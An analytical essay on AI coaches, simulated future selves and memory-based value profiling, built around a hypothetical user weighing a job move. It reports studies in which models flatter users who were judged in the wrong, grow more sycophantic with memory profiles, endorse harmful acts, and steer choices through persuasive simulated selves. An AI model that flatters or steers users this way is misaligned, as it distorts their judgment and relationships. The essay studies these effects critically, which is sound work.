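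The format did seem to affect what people talked about. Careers and business made up 52.6% of the messages in the text chats. With the portrait, reflections on life and the future were the largest topic, at 31.1%. If that holds generally, Ruth might hear more about the job when she types and more about the rest of her life when she speaks. But a few talkative people could have produced the difference, because the percentages are shares of messages and each group had only 23 people.

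People who found the conversation more persuasive also gained more future self-continuity (*r* = 0.39). Either persuasion brought them closer to the older self, or people who already felt close to it were easier to persuade. Albrecht and colleagues worry that the algorithm could replace the user as the author of the user's story. But persuasiveness was one of the eleven qualities they looked for when they chose a model for the system.

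The longest trial, by Van Gelder, Tettero and colleagues, appeared in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in May 2026 as *Stimulating Future-Oriented Thinking and Goal-Achievement Through the Future Self Using Virtual Reality*. The researchers assigned 321 first-year students in the Netherlands to a phone app, virtual reality sessions or simple goal-setting. Over three weeks, the first two groups met avatars of themselves ten years older. The paper describes no language model. In virtual reality, students recorded questions to their older selves, many of which the researchers had written. They then switched to the older avatar, listened to the questions and gave their own answers aloud.

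Both groups felt more connected to their older selves than the goal-setting group did (*d* = 0.43), and pictured them more vividly (*d* = 0.49 with the app, 0.35 in virtual reality). They also felt more positive about their future. So a person can feel closer to an older self without a language model inventing that self's life. The trial can't show whether a language model would have done better or worse, because no group used one.

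After six months, between two thirds and five sixths of the gains in connection and vividness had gone, by Van Gelder and colleagues' own figures, though they call the decline small. A small effect on general orientation to the future also disappeared. Students in virtual reality made more progress on weekly goals (*d* = 0.88), but a researcher had also checked those goals with them in person. Monthly goals, commitment to goals, impulsiveness, self-defeating behaviour, confidence in coping and grades didn't improve.

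### Simulated selves and real decisions

These trials measured how people felt about the future, but not their value priorities or decisions. In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied a situation closer to Ruth's. They recruited 192 people in the United States aged 18 to 28 who were unsure about an important decision they faced within the next year. Each participant described the decision as a choice between two options, A and B. About 37% of the decisions were about education, 26% about careers and 17% about moving, while six decisions were about relationships or family. At the start, 107 people leaned towards A, 77 towards B and 8 towards something else.

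The 37 people in the control group thought about the decision in their usual way and clicked a button when they were ready. The other four groups talked for at least seven minutes to one or more simulated versions of themselves, thirty years older. Each simulated self had an aged, moving version of the participant's face and a clone of their voice. One group met the self who had chosen option A, another met the self who had chosen B, and a third met both. The last group met both and a self who had chosen option C, which the model had made up.

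Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote each life story, and the researchers had it make every path turn out well. They wanted to show the best realistic version of each choice without favouring any of them, but this could favour the riskier option. If the move might end Ruth's relationship and staying wouldn't, showing only the best version of each choice leaves out her main reason to stay.

Afterwards, participants chose again. The counts below follow from the printed percentages and group sizes, and the last column gives the result of a two-sided Fisher's exact test on those counts:

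| Selves people met | Change of choice | Share who made it | Share in control | Printed *p* | Two-sided *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | To A | 7 of 38 (18.4%) | 3 of 37 (8.1%) | 0.068 | 0.31 |
| B only | To B | 6 of 39 (15.4%) | 1 of 37 (2.7%) | 0.054 | 0.11 |
| A and B | To either one | 13 of 38 (34.2%) | 4 of 37 (10.8%) | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| A, B and C | To the third option | 8 of 40 (20.0%) | 1 of 37 (2.7%) | 0.019 | 0.030 |

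The *p*-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the simulations had no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. The printed values for the last two rows match a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. The more common two-sided test gives about 0.03 for each. Both are still below 0.05, but neither would be after a strict correction for the five comparisons that Poonsiriwong and colleagues report.

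The evidence for the single selves is weaker. The abstract calls their effect significant, but both reported p-values are above 0.05, and the first doesn't follow from the apparent counts. The percentages can't have come from only part of each group, because with at most 38 and 37 people, 18.4% can only be 7 of 38 and 8.1% can only be 3 of 37. Those counts give p = 0.17 even with a one-sided test. Poonsiriwong and colleagues may have tested only the people who didn't already lean towards A, since nobody else could move there. But they report first leanings only for the whole sample, so readers can't check. They also give the control group's rate of moving to B as both 5.3% and 2.7%. The lower figure fits their total of four changes.

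The best-supported result is that people who met both selves changed their minds more often. Of the 13 who changed, eight moved to A and five to B. The simulations may have helped them weigh their options, or two attractive stories may have unsettled people who were already unsure. The number of changes doesn't show which explanation is right. It also doesn't show whether the simulation or the extra time and attention caused the changes, because the control group could finish thinking whenever it liked.

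The simulations didn't change how people felt significantly more than ordinary thinking did. Future self-continuity rose by 0.36 points in the control group and by 0.32 to 0.51 points in the others, but these differences weren't significant. The groups also didn't differ significantly in how much people's sense of agency or feelings of conflict changed. People who changed their choice reported weaker intentions to act on it, and the researchers didn't check later what anyone did. Ruth might leave such a conversation with a new answer she isn't very committed to, and could easily go back to her old one within days.

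### A third option in the user's own voice

The model created option C by identifying the kind of decision the person faced and combining it with the hopes they had described. If someone was torn between becoming a doctor or an engineer and had mentioned a passion for teaching, it might suggest becoming a professor of bioengineering. Eight people chose such an option, which Poonsiriwong and colleagues see as evidence that AI can widen human choice.

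There is a good case for this view. People who have spent months choosing between A and B may have stopped looking for other options, and a sensible friend would try to point out what they had missed. The model also drew on what each person had said about their goals, and 32 of the 40 people didn't take its suggestion, so most could resist it. If Ruth has never considered staying put and starting her own business, hearing about it gives her another option.

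The other reading is that a machine suggested an option and then used the user's own face and voice to recommend it. Ruth has thought about the job and about staying, so she can check what a simulated self says about either against what she already knows. But she knows almost nothing about the business, and most of what she hears about it comes from a character who started it thirty years ago and is glad she did. Participants met three selves in seven to ten minutes, so they probably spent only about three minutes with each.

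The comparison with the control group doesn't show why people chose option C, because nobody offered the control group a third option, and its members would have had to think of one themselves. A plain written suggestion might also have attracted eight people out of 40, in which case the face and voice added nothing. To test this, researchers could give one group option C in a single sentence and another group the full simulation. They could also give some people an option C that the model had written for somebody else. If people chose the mismatched option about as often as their own, their choice would depend mostly on the presentation and very little on the fit with their goals.

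Until somebody runs that experiment, the case for wider choice supports suggesting new options more than it supports suggesting them through a simulated future self. An assistant can tell Ruth in one line that she could stay and start a business. She could then ask what it would cost, how often such businesses fail and what her partner would think. She could ask the older Ruth the same questions, but the answers would come from a story that the researchers had told the model to give a happy ending.

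## Drawing on memory of past notes and chats

Ruth wrote her old notes and chats herself, mostly before anyone offered her a job, and an assistant that searches them can show her the entries it relied on. This makes them seem a safer guide than an invented older self, but the system makes the choices at most of the steps from an entry to a conclusion.

### From an entry to an insight

Ruth makes the first selection herself when she chooses what to write about. People write about what bothers them, so a bad week at work may fill pages while a happy year with her partner gets hardly a line. A participant in the study by Yun and colleagues pointed out that if she kept telling a chatbot about her job, its whole impression of her would be based on her job. Some systems also influence what people write about. *Reflective Agency* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a journaling program called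 MindScape, which varies its writing prompts according to sensor data about the user's sleep and activity.

Next, the system stores information about the user. ChatGPT, for example, keeps short notes. Dash (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analysed 2,050 of these notes from 80 people. ChatGPT had created 96% of them without being asked, and 52% contained psychological insights about the user. Dash found that 84% were directly grounded in what the person had said, and takes this as a sign that the notes are faithful. But a grounded note can still mislead. If Ruth types late one night that her town is suffocating her, a note of this is accurate about that night, but three years later it may look like a settled fact about her.

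A model can take in only so much text at once, so a system with years of entries usually fetches a few. One common method turns each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers computed so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The system does the same with Ruth's question and fetches the closest passages, often by cosine similarity:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{a \cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

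The result is 1 when the lists *a* and *b* point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. If Ruth asks about a job offer, the closest passages will tend to be about jobs. A promise she made when her partner's father died may matter more to her decision, but it doesn't resemble the question, so the system may never fetch it.

Then a model condenses the material. In Yun and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out topics from short stretches of each person's chats. The system merged any two topics with a similarity above 0.7 and kept the more descriptive label. A rule like this might merge "needs time alone" with "needs to get away from here", although only the second is a reason to move.

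Finally, the assistant offers Ruth a sentence such as "Independence keeps coming up in your notes." That may well be true of the entries it fetched, but Kim and colleagues warn that summarizing too early can cut short the ambiguity people need to interpret their own experience. Reading the same entries on her own, Ruth might have decided that she was lonely that year, or that she had a bad manager. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which people kept a greater sense of authorship when an AI made suggestions after they had finished writing rather than while they wrote.

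### How a summary turns into evidence

A summary also affects what the assistant learns next. Yun and colleagues designed Day, the chatbot in their study, to work this way. Day played a friend and ran on Claude Sonnet 4. At the start of each session, Gemini 2.5 Pro read the person's earlier messages and wrote a strategy, which the system added to Day's instructions. The strategy contained psychological insights, shared memories to mention, a profile of two or three paragraphs and goals for the conversation.

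Suppose that after a week the profile lists independence as one of Ruth's main concerns. Day asks about it, Ruth answers at length, and before the next session Gemini reads that conversation and finds more about independence. The record is accurate, but Ruth said these things in answer to a question that came from the profile.

The chatbot can also supply the interpretation. In one published message, Day tells a participant that paying so much attention to what others want has put them out of touch with their own preferences. If the participant agrees, their reply goes into the log, and a model may later count it as a sign that they value making their own choices.

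Yun and colleagues say that the chats let values emerge naturally, because Day's basic instructions never mentioned extracting them. But one version of the strategy prompt did cover values, motivations and fears, and it called for going deeper into fewer topics. The other version was meant to find parts of the person's life that Day knew nothing about, which should narrow the picture less. The study had no comparison group whose chats started afresh each time, so it can't show how much of what the models later found came from the strategies. Yun and colleagues warn that a profile can make a passing state, such as stress before an exam, look like a permanent trait, and that people may start to see themselves through the profile.

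### A prior against a handful of notes

A simple calculation shows what can happen when a strong prior meets thin evidence. Let a scale for self-direction run from 0, for somebody who doesn't care about it, to 1, for somebody who puts it above nearly everything. The estimate mixes the average of the user's notes with the prior:

$$\text{estimate} = w \times \text{average of the notes} + (1 - w) \times \text{prior}, \qquad w = \frac{n}{n + 4}$$

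Here *n* is the number of notes, and the 4 means that the prior counts for as much as four notes. Say the prior is 0.8 and Ruth's notes average 0.1, because she writes mostly about the people she looks after. With four notes, *w* is one half, so the estimate is 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45. With sixteen notes, *w* is 0.8 and the estimate falls to 0.24. The last column shows what happens if the system fetches only her notes about work, which average 0.6 because she dislikes taking orders there:

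| Notes fetched | Weight on the notes | Estimate from notes of all kinds | Estimate from work notes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.13 | 0.61 |

More notes reduce the prior's influence in both columns, but the values in the last column approach 0.6 instead of 0.1. Writing more about work won't correct that. Ruth would probably also trust the wrong answer more after a hundred entries than after four, because a hundred look like much better evidence.

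Feeding summaries back in causes a different problem. Suppose the system has four real notes and an estimate of 0.45, and it stores that estimate as a fifth note. The estimate doesn't change, because the new entry is equal to it. After twelve such summaries, the archive holds sixteen entries and the estimate is still 0.45, whereas sixteen real notes would have lowered it to 0.24. The estimate is also harder to change. One more real note at 0.1 now lowers it by 0.017, compared with 0.039 without the summaries.

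The formula only illustrates the logic and doesn't describe what happens inside a language model. Nobody has measured how many notes it would take to equal the weight of a model's prior. A model can also make the opposite mistake and read far too much into one entry.

### What a month of chats revealed

Yun and colleagues recruited 20 people in their twenties from their own networks to text Day, but the participants described 15 cultural identities between them. Each sent an average of 159 messages over about a month and also filled in the PVQ-RR. In long interviews afterwards, they judged how well the AI had extracted, imitated and explained their values.

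The extraction produced 2,207 topics, which each participant could explore as a map of their own life. Eighteen of the 20 participants agreed that the map represented their values accurately. Several noticed links they hadn't made themselves, and one compared the experience to someone holding up a mirror. But the map could show only what people had talked about, and just 6% of the topics concerned culture, where one might expect to find tradition.

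To test imitation, a model answered five questions in the participant's name. One was about wealth and one about community against individual freedom. The other three were questions that the participant would ask a potential friend, such as what love means to them. Participants saw four answers to each question without knowing where they came from, and rated them from 1 to 6, as in the questionnaire. The percentages put the averages on a scale from 0 to 100:

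| What the answer drew on | Wealth | Community or freedom | Personal questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 | 77% |
| The person's 19 questionnaire scores | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 | 73% |
| Random values | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 | 51% |
| The opposite of the person | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 | 35% |

People clearly preferred the answers that drew on their chats to the opposite ones, so the model had learned something about them, though it is less clear that it had learned their values. The ratings reflect both what an answer says and how it sounds, and the chats showed the model how each person writes. One participant recognised her exact words. Answers based on nineteen numbers from a questionnaire, without any chats, did nearly as well.

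Participants also compared pairs of charts of their values without knowing which was which. One pair showed the chart from their own questionnaire and a version with every centred score reversed, so that +2 became −2. Another pair showed the model's chart and its reverse. These are easy tests, because people's priorities have so much in common that participants would usually choose even a stranger's chart over the reversed one. Using another participant's chart for comparison would have made the test harder.

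In the last pairing, people compared the two real charts, and 15 of the 20 chose the one based on their own answers. The five who preferred the model's chart had some good reasons. One had misread several of the questions. Another thought that Koreans tend to choose the middle of a scale, and that the model had stated her views more firmly than she had.

### How close the predictions came

The model also filled in the PVQ-RR as each participant, and Yun and colleagues compared its ratings with the person's own. About 30% matched exactly and 63.6% came within one point. That sounds better than it is, because someone picking at random from the six options would come within one point 44% of the time. A stricter measure is weighted kappa:

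$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared gap between person and model}}{\text{average squared gap after shuffling the pairs}}$$

Kappa is 1 if all the model's predictions are correct, and 0 if they would be just as accurate when shuffled at random among the people.

| Value | Exact match | Within one point | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 46.0% | 79.4% | 0.41 |
| Caring for one's own circle | 47.6% | 76.2% | 0.33 |
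| Self-direction in action | 42.9% | 73.0% | 0.32 |
| Self-direction in thought | 38.1% | 74.6% | 0.01 |
| Tradition | 19.0% | 54.0% | 0.15 |
| Societal security | 20.6% | 54.0% | 0.08 |
| Power through resources | 22.2% | 49.2% | 0.11 |

Averaged over all 19 values, kappa is about 0.25. The most instructive row is self-direction in thought, where three quarters of the predictions came within a point and yet told the researchers almost nothing about who cared more. Presumably nearly everyone rated it highly. People's own answers to its three portraits were also inconsistent, so there was little for a model to predict. Achievement came out much better, which is encouraging for Ruth. (The percentages fit 21 people and not 20, so the table may include somebody the paper doesn't count.)

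The ranking of the 19 values based on the model's answers had a correlation of about 0.58 with the ranking based on people's own answers, which Yun and colleagues call moderate. As with the Dutch surveys, part of that agreement comes from priorities that most people share.

Yun and colleagues report that their models tended to overstate self-direction and understate tradition and power. They think the models probably inherited this bias from their training data, and it does resemble the leanings that audits have found. The chats suggest another explanation. One participant rated the security of his country 5 out of 6, while the model gave it 2 because he never seemed to think about it. Under the formula above, his silence would have left the prior unchanged, but the model treated it as evidence that he didn't care. Young people chatting with an imaginary friend about food and deadlines have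 few occasions to mention tradition, so a model that reasoned this way would underrate its importance to them even without a bias from training. A model could also underrate how much Ruth values her relationship if it has been secure for so long that she never writes about it.

The model could also draw too much from a small detail. It gave another participant 2 out of 6 for wanting to be wealthy, citing the cheap kebab he'd had for lunch. He had given himself 5, and he laughed at the explanation. But the participant with the low security score found his explanation convincing and began to doubt his own answer. The explanations were fluent and written in the first person, as if the participant were speaking, which is close to the situation in the choice blindness experiments.

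The 13 participants left convinced that AI can understand human values. Their opinion doesn't measure the model's accuracy, and some of them may have held it before they started. They also gave it after reading the explanations, which had led some of them to reinterpret the questionnaire or revise their view of themselves.

### Why recognition proves little

People can recognise themselves in a description that isn't about them. The psychologist Bertram Forer published the classic demonstration in 1949. He gave 39 students a personality test, and a week later handed each one what looked like an individual result. They rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5 on average. Then they learned that everyone had received the same thirteen statements, which Forer had taken mostly from an astrology book.

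One of the statements was that security is among the reader's major goals in life, and another was that the reader likes some change and variety. Schwartz puts security and the wish for novelty on opposite sides of his circle, but most people want some of each, so a student could agree with both statements. People can agree with a value profile for the same reason. If an assistant tells Ruth that she values both independence and closeness, she will probably agree, but she had asked which one comes first, and the assistant hasn't told her.

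The effect can be stronger when people believe a description is based on personal details. C. R. Snyder found in 1974 that people thought a horoscope fitted them better if they believed an astrologer had based it on their exact date of birth. A summary of Ruth's own diary draws on much more information about her, so she has more reason to accept it, including any parts that would fit almost anyone. Later research also found that people accept flattering descriptions more readily than unflattering ones.

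In Yun and colleagues' study, random answers that contained nothing about the participant still scored 51%, roughly the middle of the scale. Two participants explained that these answers were general enough to suit almost any values. Answers that drew on people's chats scored 26 points higher, so recognition is some evidence. But Ruth can't use it to check whether the assistant has ranked her values correctly, because she would need to know the ranking already.

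### How memory can make an assistant agree

An assistant with strong prior assumptions about people in general will describe Ruth as more like everybody else than she is. The opposite mistake is to repeat what she has been saying lately back to her as insight or approval. This is a form of sycophancy, and it would also make her feel understood.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a user's past chats make a model more sycophantic. Over two weeks, 38 American students each asked a chatbot an average of 90 everyday questions. The researchers then gave five models ten stories of personal conflict, each ending with a question like "Was I wrong?" The stories came from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their behaviour, and its members had decided that the writer was in the wrong in all ten. A reply counted as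 sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong.

Each model answered with no history, with a student's actual chats, and with a memory profile that a model had distilled from those chats. The increases are in percentage points:

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no history | Increase with the chats | Increase with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 12 | 45 |
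| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | 2 | 33 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | 25 | no significant change |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | 4 | 16 |

The stories were the same whichever student's history the model received, so nothing in the history could justify the behaviour. Even if a model should be gentler with a user it knows, a gentle reply could still pass, because it only had to hint at a mistake.

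The profile may not have caused the increase by itself. It came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suspect that such instructions matter more than the information a model has about the user. Two other results support this. Models with a more accurate picture of a student's personality did not agree significantly more or less often. And when the history was filled with unrelated conversations containing nothing about any user, Llama's agreement rate still rose by 15 points, Gemini's by 9 and GPT 4.1 Mini's by 5, so part of the effect seems to come from having a long history, whatever it contains.

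For political topics, how accurately a model inferred the student's views did matter. Jain and colleagues asked two of the models to explain a possible government policy on subjects such as immigration, and the students rated how close each explanation was to their own views. Access to the chats made no overall difference, but explanations came closer to a student's views when the model had inferred the student's politics more accurately. A very accurate inference added between a quarter and half a point on a four-point scale. A coach that had inferred from Ruth's chats that she was leaning towards the job might similarly start explaining her dilemma from that side.

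The study used its own memory profiles because companies don't reveal exactly how theirs work. It left out romantic conflicts, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested. GPT 5.1 didn't become more sycophantic with either kind of history, so memory doesn't inevitably have that effect.

### What agreement does to the user

Jain and colleagues measured only what models wrote. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) also measured how it affected people, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first tested 11 models, which affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In 2,000 posts from the same Reddit forum, all by writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, such as lying and forging a signature.

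Three experiments then tested the effect on 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in a dilemma and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either approved or disapproved of their actions. All participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

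| Approving reply compared with disapproving reply | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the tone (804 people) | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, varying the supposed source (801) | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat (800) | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest for real conflicts, perhaps because people already had settled views of what had happened to them. Even these effects were considerable for a single conversation. But every comparison was with a disapproving model, which may have made people humbler than they would have been on their own, so the differences don't show how much of the harm comes from flattery. Cheng and colleagues had looked for a neutral reply to use as a baseline, but found that people often took neutral replies as approval. An assistant that tries to stay out of Ruth's quarrels by saying nothing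 against her may therefore seem to be taking her side.

A warm tone didn't change these results, and neither did telling people that the reply came from a human. People trusted the approving model more and were 13% more willing to come back to it. Many described it as objective, fair or honest. If users return to the assistant that agrees with them, that assistant will also collect the longest record of what they think.

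The approving replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Cheng and colleagues didn't test models with memory, but an archive like Ruth's could easily make this worse. Her partner appears in it only as she described him, probably most often after an argument, so an assistant could quote every entry about him correctly and still have only her side of the story.

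## What coaching ethics asks, and whether an AI coach can comply

Human coaches and counsellors can steer people too, and their professional bodies have rules about it. The current code of ethics of the International Coaching Federation (ICF), the largest coaching body, took effect on April 1, 2025. Members who break it can lose their membership or credential. The American Counseling Association has a separate code for counsellors in the United States.

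### The rules for human helpers

The client sets the agenda. ICF defines coaching as "partnering with clients", and the coach and client draw up an agreement before they start, usually including the goals. Setting the agenda gets harder for the client when somebody else pays. If Ruth's current employer hired the coach, it would probably prefer her to stay, so Ruth, the coach and the employer would have to agree beforehand on what the employer may learn.

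Counsellors have a more explicit rule than coaches about handling their own values. The American Counseling Association's 2014 code requires them to know their values and "avoid imposing" them, and to seek training where they are at risk of doing so. They also may not refer a client elsewhere only because their values clash. A counsellor who thinks couples should never live apart must still help Ruth, without pressing that view on her. ICF's *Insights and Considerations for Ethics* (2025), a commentary on ICF's own code, gives coaches gentler advice. It recommends regular self-reflection, partly so that they can see where "personal values may require conscious management".

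Coaches must also look out for conflicts of interest, and ignorance is no defence if a client complains. Even a small benefit can create a conflict, such as the goodwill a coach earns by recommending a particular test provider. A coach who finds a conflict can discuss it with everyone involved, seek advice, or suspend or end the coaching.

Coaches must keep what clients tell them strictly confidential, except when the law requires disclosure or someone's safety is in danger. But coaches have no legal privilege, so a court can order them to reveal what Ruth said. ICF (2025) added a standard covering AI. Coaches remain responsible for the tools they use and need the client's informed consent. They also have to watch for signs that a client no longer benefits, and encourage her to find other help if they stop working together.

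### The rules for AI coaches

ICF's *Artificial Intelligence Coaching Framework and Standards* (2024) adapts these duties to software. The last column gives the basic requirements, some of which also have a more advanced level.

| Duty | Human coach | AI coach |
|---|---|---|
| Client's agenda | Agrees the terms with the client | Asks the client to opt in, and stays "mostly non-directive" |
| Own values | Reflects on them and manages them | Tells the client about potential biases and the evidence for them |
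| Conflicts of interest | Discloses and resolves them | Discloses who made it and who owns it |
| Confidentiality | Keeps what the client says private, with stated exceptions | Comes with documents on who at the company can see the data |
| Referral | Encourages the client to seek other help | Explains how to find a human coach, and warns that it isn't meant for mental health |

Most of these are disclosures, which software can make every time. The one about bias is harder, because Ruth's assistant would have to tell her something like "models similar to this one have tended to favour growth over connection", and the company would have to test whether that was true of its own product. At the advanced level, the company needs methods that guarantee biases are "rare or non-existent". Nobody can currently guarantee this for value leanings, and elsewhere in the same document ICF accepts that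 most AI can't eliminate bias completely.

The requirements on direction are in tension. The program should be mostly non-directive, but it must also provide some directive interactions, offer alternative perspectives and judge whether goals are realistic. At the advanced level, it suggests new goals of its own. A program could do all of this and still lead Ruth towards the job. The requirement that the program should explain most of its questions is more useful, because so much depends on which questions it chooses. If an assistant had to explain why it was asking about regret, Ruth might at least wonder what else it could have asked.

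Compliance is also voluntary. Companies can certify their own products and choose which requirements they claim to meet. The seven-person working group that developed the standards included some people from companies in the AI coaching business, such as Rocky.ai. Companies often help develop technical standards for their own industry, and ICF publishes the members' affiliations, but a coach in a similar position would have a conflict of interest to manage.

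### The non-directive ideal

The term "non-directive" comes from the American psychologist Carl Rogers, who in the 1940s objected to counsellors diagnosing clients and telling them what to do. He thought people could find their own way forward if someone listened with empathy, acceptance and sincerity. The counsellor's main tool was reflection, or restating what the client seems to think and feel. Rogers later preferred the name "client-centered".

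Critics soon pointed out that a listener directs the conversation by what he responds to. In 1955 the psychologist Joel Greenspoon asked students to say whatever words came to mind, and murmured "mmm-hmm" after every plural noun. The students produced more plural nouns, mostly without realising why. Charles Truax examined recordings of a long, successful therapy that Rogers had conducted. He reported in 1966 that Rogers responded with more warmth and understanding to some kinds of remark than to others, and that the client made most of the favoured kinds more often as the therapy went on. This was one case, and the client might have changed in those ways anyway. But if even Rogers responded selectively, other people presumably do too.

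Selective reflection can quickly skew a conversation. Suppose Ruth makes five remarks about the job and five about her partner. The coach restates four of the remarks about the job and one about her partner, and each restatement prompts one more remark on the same subject. Ruth has now made nine remarks about the job and six about her partner. A summary that gave the job 60% of the space would accurately record the conversation, even though she began with an even split.

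A non-directive coach withholds advice but still influences the client. Coaches could still aim to be less directive, since one who restates both sides of a decision evenly surely steers less than one who argues for one side. With an AI coach, someone could count how often it restates each side.

### Motivational interviewing

Motivational interviewing uses this selectivity on purpose. William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed it from the 1980s onwards, at first for people with drinking problems. Its practitioners draw the reasons for change from the client instead of lecturing. *Structured Large Language Model Workflows for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change*, by Shenoi, Li and colleagues, describes four stages: building trust, agreeing on a direction, drawing out motivation and planning.

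The method depends on distinguishing change talk, which favours the agreed change, from sustain talk, which favours leaving things as they are. The interviewer reinforces change talk with questions and reflections. When the client uses sustain talk, the interviewer doesn't reinforce it and gently leads her back to the gap between what she does and what she wants. If the goal is to stop smoking, the interviewer asks a follow-up question about "I hate coughing every morning" but mostly not about "it helps me relax".

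This is easier to defend when the client came for help with that goal. Ruth has no agreed goal, and the method would work equally well in either direction. If the coach treats the move as the change, "I'm tired of turning things down" is change talk and "his whole life is here" is sustain talk. If the coach treats a renewed commitment to her partner as the change, the labels swap. Treating the move as the change seems the more likely default, because taking the job would visibly change her life and staying would not.

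Miller and Rollnick address this problem by advising counsellors to stay deliberately neutral on choices where they have no business preferring an outcome, such as whether to have children or donate a kidney. The counsellor gives equal attention to the advantages and drawbacks of each option. They don't recommend this for everyone, and a 2015 review by Miller and Gary Rose found that weighing pros and cons tends to weaken commitment in people who are still undecided about a change. Weaker commitment is a failure for a drinker but might be a fair result for Ruth, so a coach has to know which kind of problem it is dealing with before choosing a technique.

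### A chatbot that draws out change talk

Shenoi and colleagues' chatbot, Aimi, follows the four stages. One step in the program identifies which stage the conversation has reached, another plans a response, and a third writes it. A further step checks whether the user has gone off topic. If someone brings up stress at work during a session about exercise, Aimi acknowledges it and steers the conversation back to exercise.

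In early 2025, 18 adults in Singapore each had three text sessions of about 20 minutes on becoming more active. They talked to Aimi, to a scripted chatbot, and to a member of the research group who had taken a ten-hour online course and two days of further training. An expert in motivational interviewing then coded the transcripts. The figures are medians:

| | Aimi | Novice human | Scripted chatbot |
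|---|---|---|---|
| Change talk by the client | 91% | 73% | 67% |
| Open questions, as a share of all questions | 90% | 61% | 50% |
| Complex reflections, as a share of all reflections | 67% | 50% | 0% |
| Reflections per question | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Overall rating of the coach, from 1 to 7 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |

Only the first two rows show a statistically clear difference between Aimi and the human, and even those need caution because the participants were acting. Shenoi and colleagues told them to play an inactive person, though 12 of the 18 met the usual exercise guideline. An actor may give in more easily than someone who really dislikes exercise. The human was also not an experienced coach, and typically took 38 seconds to reply, compared with Aimi's five.

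By the standards of motivational interviewing, 91% is a good score. In a conversation about Ruth's job offer, with the move as the goal, it would mean that nine tenths of what she said about the decision favoured going. A simple reflection repeats what the client said, while a complex one adds a meaning or feeling that the client hasn't put into words. Trainers regard complex reflection as a skill, but it can also introduce a model's guess about the client into the conversation.

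If anything, Aimi's users wanted more direction. One complained that Aimi asked too many questions and, even when asked for a suggestion, phrased it as a question.

### An exercise coach that changed minds more than habits

In *Bloom*, Jörke, Chung and colleagues (2026) tested a coach on people who had their own goals. Bloom is an exercise app with weekly plans, reminders and a garden on the phone's screen that grows as the user completes activities. Its coach, a cartoon bee called Beebo, runs on GPT-4o and uses techniques from motivational interviewing.

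According to Stanford HAI's *An AI Health Coach Could Change Your Mindset* (2026), a model with ordinary instructions wandered off topic, gave unsolicited advice and made assumptions about what users wanted. The researchers therefore added one set of prompts to keep the model on a fixed sequence of topics and another to make it choose a conversational technique before each reply. Jörke and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed sequence had Beebo steer the conversation and may have limited users' agency. Many users drifted into one-word answers.

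In May and June 2025, 54 people who wanted to be more active used the app for four weeks. Jörke and colleagues randomly gave 26 of them the full version and 28 a version without the language model. The second group answered the same reflective questions in writing, but got no reply. The first three rows use five-point scales:

| Change over the study | With the model | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one's activity is good for one's health | +1.2 | +0.8 |
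| Satisfaction with one's activity | +1.4 | +1.0 |
| Enjoyment of exercise | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Share of people getting 150 minutes of exercise a week | 31% to 74% | 41% to 71% |

Both groups became much more active, by about 1,700 steps a day on average. The share of people reaching 150 minutes rose more in the group with the model, but their daily steps rose by about 690 less than the other group's. None of the tests on activity found a reliable difference between the groups. Jörke and colleagues ran no significance tests on the survey answers, so the differences in beliefs could also be due to chance. In interviews, though, people who had used Beebo described more varied changes in outlook. Some had become kinder to themselves about missed days, and one had realised that digging holes in the garden counted as exercise.

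### Whether the change in outlook is a benefit

The gardener had already been digging, and the fact she learned gave her a good reason to think better of her habits. That benefited her, and it isn't steering by the definition used here. Users had also enrolled to become more active, so a coach that encouraged them was helping with a goal they had chosen.

The average result is harder to interpret. People with the model ended up more satisfied with their activity, yet they were about as active as everyone else. Beebo may have corrected an overly harsh view of themselves, its praise may have made the same amount of exercise feel like more, or both. The surveys can't show which. Jörke and colleagues point to theories in which a better outlook helps people keep up a habit for longer. It might also make them content to stop improving, and four weeks is too short to find out.

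Beliefs about exercise aren't values, but the same problem applies to both. Jörke told Stanford HAI that the design could transfer to any AI adviser that "helps you figure out what matters to you". Such an adviser might leave Ruth happier with her decision without improving it. With exercise, researchers could at least compare how people felt with what their watches recorded.

### How far a coach may go

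The strictest view is that a coach should only mirror, repeating back what the person says. It assumes that Ruth is the best authority on her own values, and that a helper's opinion tends to influence people more than it should. Both assumptions are reasonable, and the second is stronger for a machine that people take to be objective. But a coach can't mirror everything, so it has to choose what to repeat. Mirroring also repeats people's excuses. If Ruth says that her partner will be fine with it, a coach that only mirrors can't remind her that last month she said he would be miserable. And Cheng and colleagues found that people often take a neutral reply as approval.

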